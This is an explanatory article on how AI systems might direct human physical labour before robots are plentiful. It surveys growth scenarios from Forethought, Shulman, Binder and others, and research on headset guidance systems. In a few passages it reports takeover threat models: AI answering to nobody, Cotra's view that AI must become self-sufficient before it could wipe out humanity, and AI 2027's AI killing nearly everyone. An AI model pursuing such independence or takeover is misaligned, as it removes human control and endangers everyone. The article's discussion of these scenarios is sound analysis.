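# How AI systems might direct human labour during an economic transition

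## What it means for an AI to direct human work

AI-directed human labour is physical work that people do while an AI system decides which tasks they do, in what order and how. The idea comes from forecasts of very rapid economic growth in which AI systems become able to plan and supervise almost any job before robots can do physical tasks such as lifting, fitting and wiring. Until then, people would still do most of the physical work.

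An AI system might direct a technician at a half-built data centre who has to install a type of cooling pump she has never seen. She wears a helmet camera and an earpiece, both connected to the system. It tells her which bracket to pick up and where it goes, tracks her hands through the camera, and has her redo a crooked seal. The same system runs the rest of the site. It has already called an electrician over from another building so that the power supply will be ready when the pump is in place, and it has postponed a concrete pour that would have blocked the delivery road. The technician needs steady hands and some strength, but she does not need to understand the pump or be told why the pour was postponed.

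### Allocating, supervising and sequencing

The system on this imaginary site allocates, supervises and sequences work. Allocating means deciding who does what, such as sending the electrician to the pump rather than to another job. Supervising means overseeing how a worker carries out a task and judging whether the result is good enough, as with the crooked seal. Sequencing means putting tasks in order, both the steps of one installation and the larger jobs across the site.

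Allocating, sequencing and supervising work are often done separately. A taxi dispatcher assigns trips without directing the driving, and an assembly manual gives the sequence of steps but cannot detect a stripped thread. The functions also require different information. Allocating well requires information about where the workers are and what each can do. Sequencing requires knowledge of the job, especially which steps must wait for others. Supervising requires observing the work as it happens, or at least inspecting it afterwards.

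Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar coined the term "AI-directed human labour" in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They describe supervision, allocation and sequencing, though not under these headings. In their account, workers wear sensors, which could be as simple as phones with cameras and microphones, and the AI supervises them by using the recordings to give each worker specific advice in real time. It allocates and sequences work by tracking many people on a complicated project and adjusting the plan as they go. The AI also uses the recordings to find better ways of running whole factories and industries, which changes the method itself for everyone.

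### Where the definition stops

An electrician who photographs an unfamiliar panel and asks a chatbot what a label means is using AI as a tool. She chose the job, she decides what to do next, and she can ignore the answer. The technician with the earpiece has given those decisions to the AI, or her employer has done so for her. The line between the two cases is not sharp, because an electrician who asks about every step and always follows the chatbot's suggestions is effectively under its direction. Algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor, evaluate or discipline workers, already includes some direction of this kind.

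At the other extreme is a factory where AI-controlled machines do all the work. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how manufacturing could change. People now make things with their hands or supervise computer-controlled machines, but later AI could replace the human guidance and robots could replace the human hands. These two substitutions need not happen together. AI-directed human labour exists when AI has replaced the guidance but robots have not replaced the hands. In practice, crews would include both people and robots much of the time, since Forethought expects the share of physical work that people do to fall gradually as robots improve.

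The definition does not specify who gives the AI its goals. A construction firm might own the system and employ the technician in the ordinary way, with the AI acting like a site manager who answers to the board. Alternatively, the AI might answer to nobody. The technician's day could look much the same in both cases, though much else would differ.

### Some terms

Cognitive labour is work that a person could do entirely through a computer, such as planning, design and administration. Physical labour requires a body or a machine at the place where the work happens. Most manual jobs involve plenty of both. In a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that even in an advanced factory, employers mostly do not pay a worker for moving her hands, because much of her time goes into looking at things and deciding what to change. An AI that took over the looking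 and deciding would therefore split individual jobs, leaving the worker with the part that needs a body.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, here means AI able to do essentially all remote work at a competitive cost. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adopts a different definition, which requires performance above at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Neither definition requires physical abilities, so AGI in either sense could arrive when there are very few capable robots.

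An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in AI capability caused by AI improving AI. Its physical counterpart, an industrial explosion, is rapid growth in production caused by machines building more machines. These machines need not look like people. The literature's term is "actuator", which means any device that moves or acts on physical things, from a robot arm to an excavator.

Forethought expects the industrial explosion to start later than the intelligence explosion, partly because data on physical tasks are expensive to gather. Office work, by contrast, leaves behind documents, meeting notes and potentially screen recordings from which an AI can learn. Also, once a developer has trained a powerful AI system, millions of copies can run in parallel, whereas manufacturing millions of humanoid robots would take years even with a perfect design. If that is right, there will be a period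 when AI systems can give plenty of good instructions but there are too few robots to carry them out, so human workers could do the physical work under AI direction.

### From *Manna* to the growth scenarios

Fiction depicted workers directed by software well before anyone included them in a theory of economic growth. Marshall Brain's *Manna* (2003) begins at Burger-G, a fast-food restaurant where a program called Manna talks staff through their shifts over headsets. When an employee named Jane enters the restroom to clean it, a position tracker in her headset registers her arrival, and Manna tells her to put a warning cone outside the door. Each time she answers "OK", Manna gives her the next step, first to block the door open and then to fetch the bucket and mop. When she has finished, Manna immediately gives her another task and may send a colleague to inspect the room.

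Manna gains new powers with each version. It schedules hours from the start. Version 2.0 can telephone replacements when somebody fails to turn up, version 3.0 can fire people, and version 4.0 compares the time each task takes with an industry average and tells workers when they are slow, for example when they take 4 minutes 10 seconds over a job that averages 3 minutes 30. By then the program also arranges work outside the firm. To get its parking lot repainted, the restaurant's system collects bids from local contractors' systems, checks references and schedules the work in less than ten seconds. At a supercentre with about fifty people on the floor, Manna plans walking routes and staggers breaks so that one employee can go a full shift without meeting another.

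Two features of the story matter for comparison with what came later. First, Manna has almost no visual information about the shop. It tracks where people are, but otherwise relies on workers saying "OK", on colleagues' inspections and on employees it sends round to look; computer vision matures only about a decade later in the plot. Second, Manna gets more out of people mainly by removing idle time from work they could already do. Its staff are easy to replace and earn the minimum wage, and because the systems share performance records, a worker who loses one job may be unable to get another with any employer. Brain does extend the method to surgery, where the software splits an operation into narrow steps, but technicians are still trained for their step.

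Twenty years later, Shulman described a more ambitious system on the Dwarkesh Podcast. His worker has no training or expertise in the field. An AI directs her movements through a smartphone on a headset, acting as a "guide and coach" more skilful than any human one. The phone's camera lets the AI see her work, which Manna could not do. With the AI's skill, a person on very low wages could become highly productive by "just being the hands for an AI".

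Later versions mostly take for granted the reasoning that led Shulman there. He and Patel had been discussing how AI systems that become very capable on servers could change anything in the physical world. Shulman's general rule was that improvements take effect first where they apply to things that already exist. Better software immediately upgrades every AI chip its owner can reach, while a better chip design takes months to yield its first chips and does nothing for the old ones. So he looked for existing physical equipment that AI could use immediately. Cars and industrial robots qualify, but there are not many robots. He estimated that the robot industry produces hundreds of thousands a year and has revenue in the tens of billions of dollars, compared with more than 60 million cars a year and over two trillion dollars for the automobile industry.

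He then considered what a human body provides. Brainpower would be abundant, and wheels can do much of the work of legs, but robot hands are scarce and expensive, partly because makers lack software that can control them and so produce few. People already have billions of hands, though, and there are billions of smartphones through which to direct them. On this view, humanity is an installed base, like the stock of chips, and better instructions can upgrade it without new hardware. Its first large project would be to build robots, which would in time make the human hands unnecessary.

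The comparison with chips is illuminating, but the argument relies heavily on it. Unlike a chip, which runs new software exactly as written, a person has to hear and understand an instruction, then make a movement that may take practice, and she may refuse. Shulman allows for some of this when he adds that virtual and augmented reality could help people get better at the motions, which concedes that they would not be good at them straight away. Forethought also concedes that, although the phase could in principle spread quickly because it requires only cognitive advances, the actual pace would depend on human adaptability and regulation.

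Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI's Superalignment team, brought the idea to a wider audience in 2024 but covered it much more briefly. *Situational Awareness* describes it in part of one sentence in the chapter *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, where factories go from human-run to "AI-directed using human physical labor" and soon afterwards to running on robots alone. He is brief because he regards robotics as mainly a problem of machine-learning algorithms, which automated AI researchers would probably solve, and he doubts that robots would delay progress by more than a few years. He therefore sees human workers directed by AI as a temporary measure that matters less the faster robotics advances.

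*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes AI systems designing the first sophisticated general-purpose robots and managing the people who build and test them. It also suggests that AI scientists might manage people running physical experiments, often many at a time, until robots could take over the laboratory work as well. Davidson and Hadshar's note followed in May and presented AI-directed labour as the first of three stages of an industrial explosion, with a rough estimate of how much it might add to output.

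Damon Binder's 2026 series on the growth of an automated economy focuses on whether, given AGI, anyone would know which machines to build in place of human workers. Binder concludes that the answer is probably yes. During the years it takes to build enough of these machines, people who had left other occupations could do the tasks that take longest to automate, such as connecting cables that are out of sight.

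### What kind of evidence this is

*Manna* is fiction, and the other texts are arguments about a future that their authors regard as uncertain. A 2024 Axios article, *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, called Aschenbrenner's essay useful but noted that it relies on a lot of speculation and projection. Shulman was thinking aloud in a long conversation. Davidson and Hadshar call their text a "rough research note" and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions.

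The growth scenarios share much of their reasoning, so the agreement between them is weak evidence. Shulman said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that Davidson's earlier report on the speed of AI progress grew out of Shulman's own work, and that he had advised on it. Aschenbrenner cites both men in support of his view of the intelligence explosion. Forethought thanks Moorhouse for feedback and credits Binder with pointing out one of its methods. Binder cites Shulman, as well as Davidson and Hadshar, for the claim that AI direction could make people productive at unfamiliar manual work. This overlap is normal in a small research community and does not make the idea wrong.

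No economy has been through a phase of this kind, so the available evidence covers only parts of it. There is evidence about allocation from workplaces where software already assigns tasks, and about supervision from experiments in which novices follow step-by-step guidance. These results cannot simply be added up to predict the effect on a whole economy. A worker who gains from good instructions in a well-equipped plant may gain much less if ten others need the same crane. When Shulman suggested that output per worker around the world might rise five- or tenfold, he called this a naive view that ignores the time needed to build new tools for the workers.

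## The phases that the scenarios propose

Several of the growth scenarios divide the transition into phases. Davidson and Hadshar's note for Forethought does so most explicitly, with three stages: AI-directed human labour, fully autonomous robot factories and nanotechnology. Growth comes from a different source in each stage. When that source runs out, growth slows and firms have a reason to move to the next stage.

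### Davidson and Hadshar's three stages

In the first stage, output rises because people work more effectively. Pay varies widely between workers and over a single career, which Forethought takes as evidence that some people produce far more than others. Even the best workers may not have reached the limits of what a human body can do. AI instruction could bring ordinary workers close to the level of the best, or beyond it. Better planning would make whole firms more productive, and former office workers would join the physical workforce. Forethought roughly guesses that physical output would grow about tenfold.

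These gains come only once. When everyone already follows very good instructions, better instructions add little, and there are only so many people to instruct. A firm that wants more physical work done must then use machines, so Davidson and Hadshar expect this demand to drive the development of robots that can fully replace people. The limit may be less firm than the scheme suggests. When a reader questioned the idea of a one-time gain, one of the authors replied that it would be spread over years, and that AI might keep finding better ways to organise companies for a long time.

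In the second stage, machines build more machines. Forethought describes a network of factories that can reproduce itself, with each factory making parts for machines that make parts for other machines. An individual robot probably could not copy itself. Many of the first robots might be humanoid, because most of today's equipment suits human workers, but more specialised shapes would be more efficient later. Robots might make other robots before they do much else, since that would be such a valuable use of them.

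In the first stage, AI direction multiplies output by some factor k, so output goes from Y to kY and then levels off. In this stage, robots and factories build more of themselves. If the stock can double in time T and all of it keeps building, then after time t it is 2^(t/T) times its original size. Better technology also shortens T. Davidson and Hadshar reason that if robots become twice as easy to make, their growth rate doubles.

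Growth of this kind would continue until engineers reached the physical limit on how fast they could build objects of a given size. Smaller objects are quicker to build because they have more surface area for their volume through which to take in material. Bacteria, for example, reproduce faster than large animals. Designers would therefore have a reason to keep making machines smaller. This would lead to the third stage, in which very small actuators assemble a very wide range of structures until matter and energy run short.

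Nanotechnology is the most speculative part of the scheme. One reader objected that microorganisms multiply quickly largely because they feed on ready-made organic compounds, whereas industrial machines have to refine rock. The reader also argued that tiny machines in a large pile would shed heat no better than one big machine. A reply cited duckweed as a counterexample because it makes its own food from sunlight and can still double within days. The first stage requires no advance in physical technology, so it does not depend on the outcome of this dispute.

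### The handover from people to robots

At present, people and specialised robots share the physical work, and people direct it. In Forethought's account, AI first takes over the direction, and robots then gradually take over the physical work, until people do only the tasks in which they have a strong comparative advantage. These could include tasks that robots do better. If a robot is slightly better than a person at threading cables but much better at welding, its owner gains more by having it weld and leaving the cables to people. In the end, robots outperform the best human workers at every task and are plentiful enough to do them all. Davidson and Hadshar think this is feasible because the human body shows that human-level physical abilities are possible, and evolution is unlikely to have reached the limit.

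While there are far fewer robots than people, doubling the number of robots hardly changes total output. Eventually there are enough robots that growth in their number determines how fast the whole economy grows, and Forethought thinks this would probably happen before full automation. The economy could therefore be growing explosively while people still worked on the factory floor, some of them operating older machines until manufacturers had made replacements that suited robots.

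Davidson and Hadshar add that none of the stages is inevitable. They expect economic incentives to carry the process through each stage unless people choose otherwise, for example by not pursuing explosive industrial growth beyond a certain point or by not fully automating physical labour. A reader suggested naming the stages after what improves in each, as the optimisation, automation and miniaturisation of labour. One of the authors agreed that these names describe the underlying dynamics better. The names also make it easier to see how the stages could overlap, since a firm can optimise some jobs while it automates others.

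### Why cognitive work might come first

The scheme begins with human workers because Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to master cognitive tasks before physical ones. They point out that data on physical tasks is costly to collect and that cognitive tasks are less wide-ranging, especially in important fields such as AI research. Cognitive work is also entirely virtual, so an AI can do it without handling physical problems such as a jammed bolt or a wet floor.

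Forethought also compares rates of progress. By its figures, the computing power that a dollar buys in AI chips doubles about every two years, and AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less. Robot technology might take one to four years to do the same, so the ranges overlap. The robot figures come from Goldman Sachs, which estimated that costs had recently fallen by 40% a year, after earlier forecasting falls of 15–20%. One reader pointed out that the chart behind the chip figure looks more like a doubling every four to five years since 2008, and a co-author agreed. On that reading, algorithms are the only clear case of cognitive technology improving faster than robotics. Rates alone cannot show which kind of work AI will master first, because that also depends on how far each technology still has to go.

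The three main reasons support an early intelligence explosion better than they support an early start to directed labour. AI research may be a narrow field, but running a building site requires broad knowledge. A system that supervises a technician has to recognise many kinds of parts and know what a badly fitted seal looks like, and it would learn this from physical data that are expensive to collect. Workers' cameras would provide such data once the phase was under way, but the first systems would have to work without those data. The AI could leave the control of movement to the worker, however, because a person told to "turn the bracket over" supplies the grip, balance and force.

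Tacit knowledge, which skilled people have but have not written down, could delay even this. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee consider what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left only the machines and textbooks. Lee, who writes *Understanding AI*, thinks it might take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories, because thousands of specialists know things such as which settings a particular machine needs. An AI without that knowledge could not pass it on to a newcomer. Cotra, of METR, which evaluates AI systems, replies that companies would train AI on such knowledge because automating the work would be profitable. She adds that a highly intelligent system could learn new tasks from textbooks and by trial and error. If she is right about the training, the first people AI directed in such a factory might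 well be its existing experts, who would teach the system while it learned to instruct others.

### Too little skill or too few machines

Binder disputes the idea that AI would master cognitive work well before it could control robots. In *The AI industrial explosion part 5*, he points out that people already drive vehicles, operate factories, direct air traffic and perform surgery remotely. If AGI can do essentially all remote work, it should be able to do these jobs too, given suitable machines. One could define AGI to cover programming and paperwork but not operating machines. Binder accepts that such a system is logically possible but thinks actual progress is unlikely to produce it, because the full range of remote work requires real-time control, spatial reasoning, physical prediction and the ability to keep learning. A person with these abilities can operate an unfamiliar machine passably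 within hours and proficiently within months.

Binder regards work that needs quick, fine control of force as the hardest case. Large AI models are too slow to correct a grip many times a second. Robotics companies already get round this by combining a large model, which decides what to do, with a fast controller that carries out the movement. Binder cites Physical Intelligence's π0, Google's Gemini Robotics and Figure's Helix. He also blames weak software for the limits of today's automated vehicles. Waymo's robotaxis need maps and custom software for each new city, but a system with human-level intelligence would not.

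In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) expects that when AGI arrives there will be too few machines for it to operate. He thinks this shortage would delay growth by several years, and that not knowing which machines to build would add little to the delay, because engineers could improve the robots while factories were already producing them. In the meantime, investors might compete for machinery and construction workers, the prices of physical goods might rise, and idle factories might reopen. More people might also take factory jobs for as long as the boom lasted.

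Binder calculates that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because everyone whom machines had replaced in the other 19 tasks could move to the remaining one. This assumes that they could learn that task, which AI direction would help them do.

The two explanations imply different endings for the human phase. If robots lack skill, the phase ends when researchers teach them to do the work. If there are too few robots, people and robots work side by side under the same AI from the start, and the phase ends when factories have made enough robots. Cheaper manufacturing would directly shorten the phase in the second case, but it would help little in the first until robots became more capable.

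Much of the disagreement comes from Binder's definition of AGI. If remote work includes operating a crane from a control room, an AI that can do all remote work can operate cranes almost by definition. An AI might be able to instruct a technician well before it could do all remote work, since instruction does not require split-second control. People could therefore start working under AI direction because robots lacked skill, and continue because there were too few robots. Readers of *The AI industrial explosion part 5* argued instead that better simulations and control software could greatly improve existing robots before AGI, which would leave fewer jobs for people to do under direction.

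Cotra and Lee disagree about whether humanoid robots are of little use today because of their "brains" or their bodies. Cotra leans towards the brains. Lee points to the bodies, and thinks neither better AI nor greater numbers would solve the problem. He thinks robot hands are far behind human ones in touch and precision, and that durability matters just as much. A human body can work for decades, whereas a robot that needs repairs every week is not economically viable. If he is right, people would keep doing physical work until engineers built better robot bodies.

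Binder's argument also assumes AGI from the outset. Moorhouse (2026) interviewed him about the series in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*. The person who shared the episode on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but barely address how likely it is. Similarly, he gives good reasons to expect a human phase if AGI arrives while robots are scarce, but he says little about how likely those conditions are.

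### Other ways of dividing the transition

*AI 2027* is a fictional account of an AI race between the United States and China, with two endings. In the ending where the race continues, both countries set up special economic zones, waive regulations there, and have an AI act as central planner. People who have lost their jobs elsewhere move to the zones for very high salaries and company shares. The American AI, Agent-5, uses smartphones and augmented-reality glasses to instruct them in every detail of factory construction, which helps because its designs are generations ahead of existing ones. Most of the new capacity is used to build more capacity, and the zones soon produce huge numbers of robots. Human labour eventually becomes obsolete except in a few niches, such as finding disused equipment to sell for scrap.

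The passage about phones and glasses links to Shulman's interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, so it repeats his idea rather than independently supporting it. In the other ending, where the American developer slows down to make its AI safer, the AI still designs robots at superhuman speed. The delay comes from buying and assembling equipment and from making and transporting the machines, which closely resembles the shortage Binder describes.

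In her conversation with Lee, Cotra describes self-sufficient AI as AI systems and infrastructure that could keep growing their own population without any human labour, mental or physical. If a plague killed everyone, the systems could still run the power plants, repair what broke and mine quartz to make new chips. Cotra thinks AI would have to become self-sufficient before it could wipe out humanity. *AI 2027* fits that order, since Agent-5's successor kills nearly everyone only after robots have taken over production.

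Because self-sufficiency would come late, Cotra also proposes weaker milestones, defined by how many people the AI still needs and how much expertise they must have. One example is an AI population that depends on millions of robots and a thousand unskilled workers with head-mounted cameras and earpieces. Cotra and Lee agree that such a milestone would come earlier, but Lee thinks the AI would need far more people, perhaps tens of millions, because mines, telephone poles and crawl spaces are spread around the world, and somebody would have to be at each site even if machines did 99% of the work there. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems also depend on tens of millions of people. Under her approach, researchers could track the number of people needed as it fell, instead of looking for a boundary between two phases.

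*Android Dreams*, another scenario, starts with robots. A fictional company named Waytek deploys them for a few narrow jobs, such as folding laundry, basic food processing and sorting packages, and they improve from 80% to 95% of human speed. People supervise the robots and help when they get stuck or break down. The company's growth depends on how fast it can collect data and fit the robots into its customers' operations, which takes as much time as solving the AI problem.

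Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology research, doubts that factories would need human-like robots. *Toward deep automation* compares 1,000 general-purpose robots with a chain of 1,000 simple devices that each make a single motion. If a product takes 1,000 motions to make and both set-ups work at the same speed, both finish one product, on average, in the time a single motion takes. But if each simple device costs a hundredth as much as a robot and moves ten times as fast, the chain produces 1,000 times as much for the same money.

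Factories seldom build such chains for new products because designing them is expensive, and Drexler expects AI to reduce that cost. He cites an early example from a BBC report about a Chinese firm that makes a chess-playing robot, whose arm would have pushed the price to around $40,000. The firm claims that AI-assisted engineering brought the cost down to $1,000. One company's account is weak evidence, but it illustrates the kind of saving he has in mind. People would still do some of the work in his version, because assembling one-off machines requires adaptability, and he notes that manufacturers would rely on human labour when they needed it. He considers this assembly among the least important work to automate because it happens rarely.

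| Source | Who does the physical work at first | What changes this | What is left for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | People under AI direction, with some robots | Directed labour reaches its limits and demand for robots grows | Tasks with a comparative advantage, then possibly none |
| Aschenbrenner | People, first under human managers and then under AI | Automated AI researchers solve robotics | No work in the factories |
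| Binder | People and the few robots that exist | Factories produce enough machines | The tasks that are hardest to automate |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Displaced workers whom an AI instructs | The zones mass-produce robots | A few niche trades |
| Cotra and Lee | People with cameras and earpieces, alongside machines | Machines can maintain and expand themselves | Nothing essential for Cotra; for Lee, a small share for a long time |
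| *Android Dreams* | Narrow robots in a few jobs, people elsewhere | Firms collect more data and integrate more robots | Supervision and help when robots fail |
| *Toward deep automation* | Specialised machines and people | AI makes it cheap to design new machines | Occasional work that needs adaptability |

In the last two scenarios, people still work, but AI has little direct control over them. Someone who frees a jammed laundry robot might follow instructions on a screen, but the robots do most of the work and she keeps them running. Lee expects something similar in most industries, with cheap specialised machines doing 95–99% of a job and a person loading, unloading or repairing them. This arrangement could develop from today's automation without a sudden change in who gives the orders.

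### Whether the human phase could be skipped

Some readers of Davidson and Hadshar's note doubted that the first stage would happen. One saw little point in instructing people when an AI could take over an old factory and adapt the machines and drones already available. This reader argued that people need practice to develop muscle memory, and that an advanced AI would keep changing the production process before they could develop it, while software to control a machine could train in a virtual environment within minutes.

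The point about muscle memory is a good reason to doubt that instruction alone could teach delicate work. It applies less to work such as carrying, positioning and bolting, which most people can do adequately after a short explanation. Converting an old factory involves a lot of this simpler work, since someone has to move the machines, attach sensors and run cables. Binder notes that AGI could use the millions of existing industrial robot arms for many more tasks, but he also says that there are nowhere near enough arms, robot bodies and sensors to automate today's production. Adapting existing machines would therefore reduce the need for people in highly automated plants, while increasing the demand for people to install and convert equipment.

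Another reader suggested that general-purpose robots might already be common when the intelligence explosion begins. Manufacturers have already built many cars and drones that could do more with better AI, and the same could happen with robots. Binder likewise expects that the later AGI arrives, the more robots will already be in use. If robots are already common, the human phase could be short, or affect only the industries with the fewest robots.

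The first two stages might also happen at the same time in different places. One reader argued that existing workplaces are full of unwritten knowledge, such as which machine needs a screw tightened before use, so AI would take time to learn how they work. A government could avoid this by building a fully automated chain of production in a special zone. Established companies outside the zone would supply it at first, so ordinary workers would still help to build it. The zone could skip directed labour while the older economy went through it.

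A more radical suggestion was that AI could replace robots with engineered animals. Fruit flies can double their combined weight every few days, and a reader imagined an AI redesigning them to multiply and then merge into large creatures able to build factories. A population of 1,000 flies weighing 1 milligram each would need about 50 doublings to reach the weight of 10 billion 100-kilogram creatures, which would take about 100 days at two days per doubling.

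The biology is doubtful, although the arithmetic is correct. Another reader objected that designing such organisms would require an AI with a vastly superhuman understanding of biology, which would make the rest of the analysis irrelevant. One of the note's authors pointed out that metamorphosis changes a single organism rather than combining millions of them, and that larger, more complex organisms generally reproduce more slowly. It was also unclear how the flies would receive instructions or adapt to the economy's needs.

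Davidson nevertheless allowed some chance of skipping the second stage, the robot phase, and going straight to nanotechnology or small-scale biotechnology. He said that the three stages were never meant to rule this out. His example does not show that AI could do without people in the first stage. Cotra similarly suggests that AI might reach self-sufficiency through small biological machines before it had enough robots. In her scenario, superintelligent systems in a data centre still direct people, as well as robots, in the laboratory research to develop these machines.

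How much human work such a shortcut would require depends on how capable the AI is at the start. According to one author, the note assumes abundant AI labour at the level of top human experts and nothing stronger. A reader thought a more powerful system might develop nanotechnology in one laboratory within days, leaving little reason to build large robots. Another replied that the AI might first need far more computing power to design the technology, and that hired workers and clumsy robots would have to build the extra chips and data centres. In *AI 2027*, a superintelligent AI likewise directs large numbers of people, because intelligence alone does not give it factories.

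## How an AI would instruct and check one worker

However long the human phase lasts, it requires AI systems that can talk a person through work she has never done before. Forethought describes this kind of supervision only briefly. Sensors would record the work, and the AI would have to estimate how far the job has got, choose the next action and tell the worker what to do. It would then check what she did and correct her if necessary. It might repeat these steps hundreds of times a day, and a mistake in one round can carry over into the next.

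Suppose the technician at the data centre later has to replace a worn-out cooling pump. An experienced fitter would cut the power and lock the switch, close the valves on both sides of the pump, drain it, unbolt it and clean the pipe ends. He would then fit new gaskets (the soft rings that seal each joint), bolt in the new pump, refill it, let the air out and look for leaks. The technician has never done any of this, so she relies on the AI in her earpiece.

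### Recording the work

The camera misses the pressure gauge behind the technician and any valve handle that her sleeve covers. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Co-Embodied Intelligence for Scientific Experimentation and Manufacturing*, describe a similar limit in APEX, a headset system they built for cleanrooms, where engineers make microscopic devices. APEX's goggles record video, hand movements and gaze, and they map the room so that the software can tell which machine the wearer is using. But the software can read a machine's settings only when the wearer looks at the display, and having to check it regularly may interrupt her work. Lin and colleagues suggest networking the machines so that they transmit their own status. Similarly, a scientist who took part in *Beyond the Desk* (2026), a study of how AI might help with bench work, sketched a system that would detect an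 open incubator door in an empty room and sound an alert in the room where she was working.

A system also has to decide which moments of the video to examine. *Pro²Assist* (2026) describes software for augmented-reality glasses, which overlay text and images on the wearer's view. The software uses her head movements and movement in the video to pick out moments when she probably needs help. A simpler method is to check at fixed intervals. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *GuideMe*, using Gemini 3 Pro on videos of people cooking, exercising and handling equipment. When the model checked every two seconds instead of every second, its score fell from 47.9 to 40.8 out of 100 because it missed fast actions. Checking twice a second doubled the number of checks without raising the score.

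Video does not show how hard the technician is pressing. Clara Collier, who moderated the conversation between Cotra and Lee, mentioned an argument by the roboticist Rodney Brooks that engineers lack sensors for the touch signals behind human dexterity. An AI can leave the gripping to the technician, but she would have to tell it what she feels.

### Working out how far the job has got

The technician opens the drain, and after a few minutes the water stops. The pump may be empty, or a flake of rust may have blocked the outlet. The AI cannot tell which from a single picture, so it needs to know how long the water ran, how much the pump holds and whether she closed both valves first.

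APEX divides this kind of reasoning between several AI agents. One describes the equipment, materials and hand movements in each picture, and is instructed not to guess what the wearer intends. Another compares the descriptions with the written procedure. It identifies three actions that the current step requires, looks for evidence of each, and moves to the next step only when it judges the current one complete. Lin and colleagues report that APEX was 51% more accurate at tracking steps than general multimodal models, which can process images as well as text. In *Teaching LLMs to See and Guide* (2025), a model also gave more accurate and complete guidance when its input included the current step, the hand actions and the earlier dialogue, so good records of the job appear to matter as well as good vision.

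They matter even more because models may keep little of the video. In Liu and colleagues' main test, a model could use only the last 60 seconds of video and a written log of what the assistant had already said. With those limits, an AI halfway through a two-hour pump job would know that the technician had locked the power switch earlier only if it had mentioned this at the time.

### Deciding when to speak

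Once the AI knows what stage the job has reached, the next action is often obvious, because the manufacturer's instructions give the order. Deciding whether to say anything is harder. *FLUID* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied how people decide this, using recordings in which a human instructor watched someone's camera view remotely and talked them through a task such as making coffee. When people had seen the recipe beforehand, only 12.9% of the steps they completed required a comment, compared with 65.9% when they relied on the instructor throughout. A technician replacing her first pump would therefore need far more guidance than one replacing her tenth, and an AI that announced every step would soon get in the way.

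Zhao and colleagues then played the recordings to five AI systems, including Gemini 3.8 Live and an agent they had built, and scored what the systems said. Unprompted help earned full marks if it came as soon as there was enough evidence that the person needed it, and lost marks if it came earlier. Later help scored √cos(πd/2), where d is the fraction of the remaining useful time that had passed. A warning halfway through that time scored 0.84, and one nine-tenths of the way through scored 0.40. Silence and wrong advice scored zero. The human instructors averaged above 0.88, while every AI system scored below 0.07.

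Zhao and colleagues' agent typically began answering a question after about 1.2 seconds, so slow replies were not the main problem. When the researchers made Gemini speak at the right moments, its score for unprompted help on the coffee-style recordings rose from 0.06 to 0.26. When they also told it what had just happened in the task, the score reached 0.35. Together, these two changes closed about a third of the gap with the human instructors.

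Talking more did not solve the problem either. Zhao and colleagues tested a version of their agent in which a language model decided whether to speak. It made about 15 unprompted remarks a minute, and its score rose from 0.05 to 0.12. But 62% of its remarks were repeats, and it talked over the person for three-quarters of the time they were speaking.

The comparison with people is somewhat unfair to the AI systems. Zhao and colleagues used what these same instructors had done to decide when help was due, so the instructors were almost bound to score well, and a system that offered a different but useful tip got no credit. But they also made the test easier by giving each system the true record of the earlier conversation, which protected it from the effects of its own previous mistakes.

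### Telling the worker

A correct instruction can still fail if the worker can't tell what it refers to. If the AI says "close that valve" when two are in view, the technician may close the wrong one. Likewise, the AI can understand her question "is this one off?" only if it can tell what she is pointing at. *EgoInstruct* (2025), which analysed recordings of face-to-face teaching, left interpreting words such as "this" and "here" to future work, along with estimating how much a learner has understood. A headset can reduce the ambiguity by highlighting the correct handle. With only an earpiece, the AI would have to say "the red handle on your left" and wait until her hand was on it.

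A delay of a second or so hardly matters when the technician is choosing a gasket, but it is too long when a spanner is slipping. One remedy is to prepare instructions in advance. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a survey, describes an assistant called Satori that predicts the next step and has the guidance ready before the wearer finishes the current one. On several measures, users rated its guidance no worse than guidance written by designers and delivered by a hidden person, but delays and the glasses' limited field of view still interrupted the work. Preparing instructions also helps only while the job goes to plan, because the AI has to recognise an unexpected mistake before it can warn the technician.

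### An error that the AI catches and one that it misses

The technician takes a new gasket from the wrong bag. It has the right diameter but is too thin. The part number on the bag is in view, so the AI compares it with the parts list and tells her to put the gasket back. This mistake is easy to catch because the label is visible and there is a written standard to compare it with.

APEX caught a similar mistake on a machine that etches patterns with plasma. The procedure called for 50 watts for 30 seconds, the user entered 100 watts for 10 seconds, and the headset displayed a warning with the correct values. Lin and colleagues tested four kinds of error on this machine: opening the chamber too early, entering wrong settings, starting before the set-up was complete and stopping too soon. APEX's average accuracy was 96%. All four errors show up on a display or in the order of events, so the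 result is little evidence of how well APEX would catch errors that someone has to detect by feel.

The technician makes one of those mistakes next. As she bolts in the new pump, one bolt enters its hole at a slight angle and the threads cross. The bolt turns stiffly from the start, but she assumes this is normal. The AI has told her to tighten each bolt until her torque wrench clicks, which it does at a set turning force. The wrench clicks, the bolt looks much like the others on camera, and the AI moves on. But the crossed threads caused the resistance, so the bolt is barely clamping the joint. The pump passes a quick low-pressure leak check and starts dripping that night.

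An experienced fitter would have felt something wrong within the first turn of the bolt. The AI had no sense of touch, but it could have asked her to start each bolt with her fingers and say whether it turned freely. It would have had to know that threads sometimes cross and that she could feel this with her fingers, which the pump's manual may not mention.

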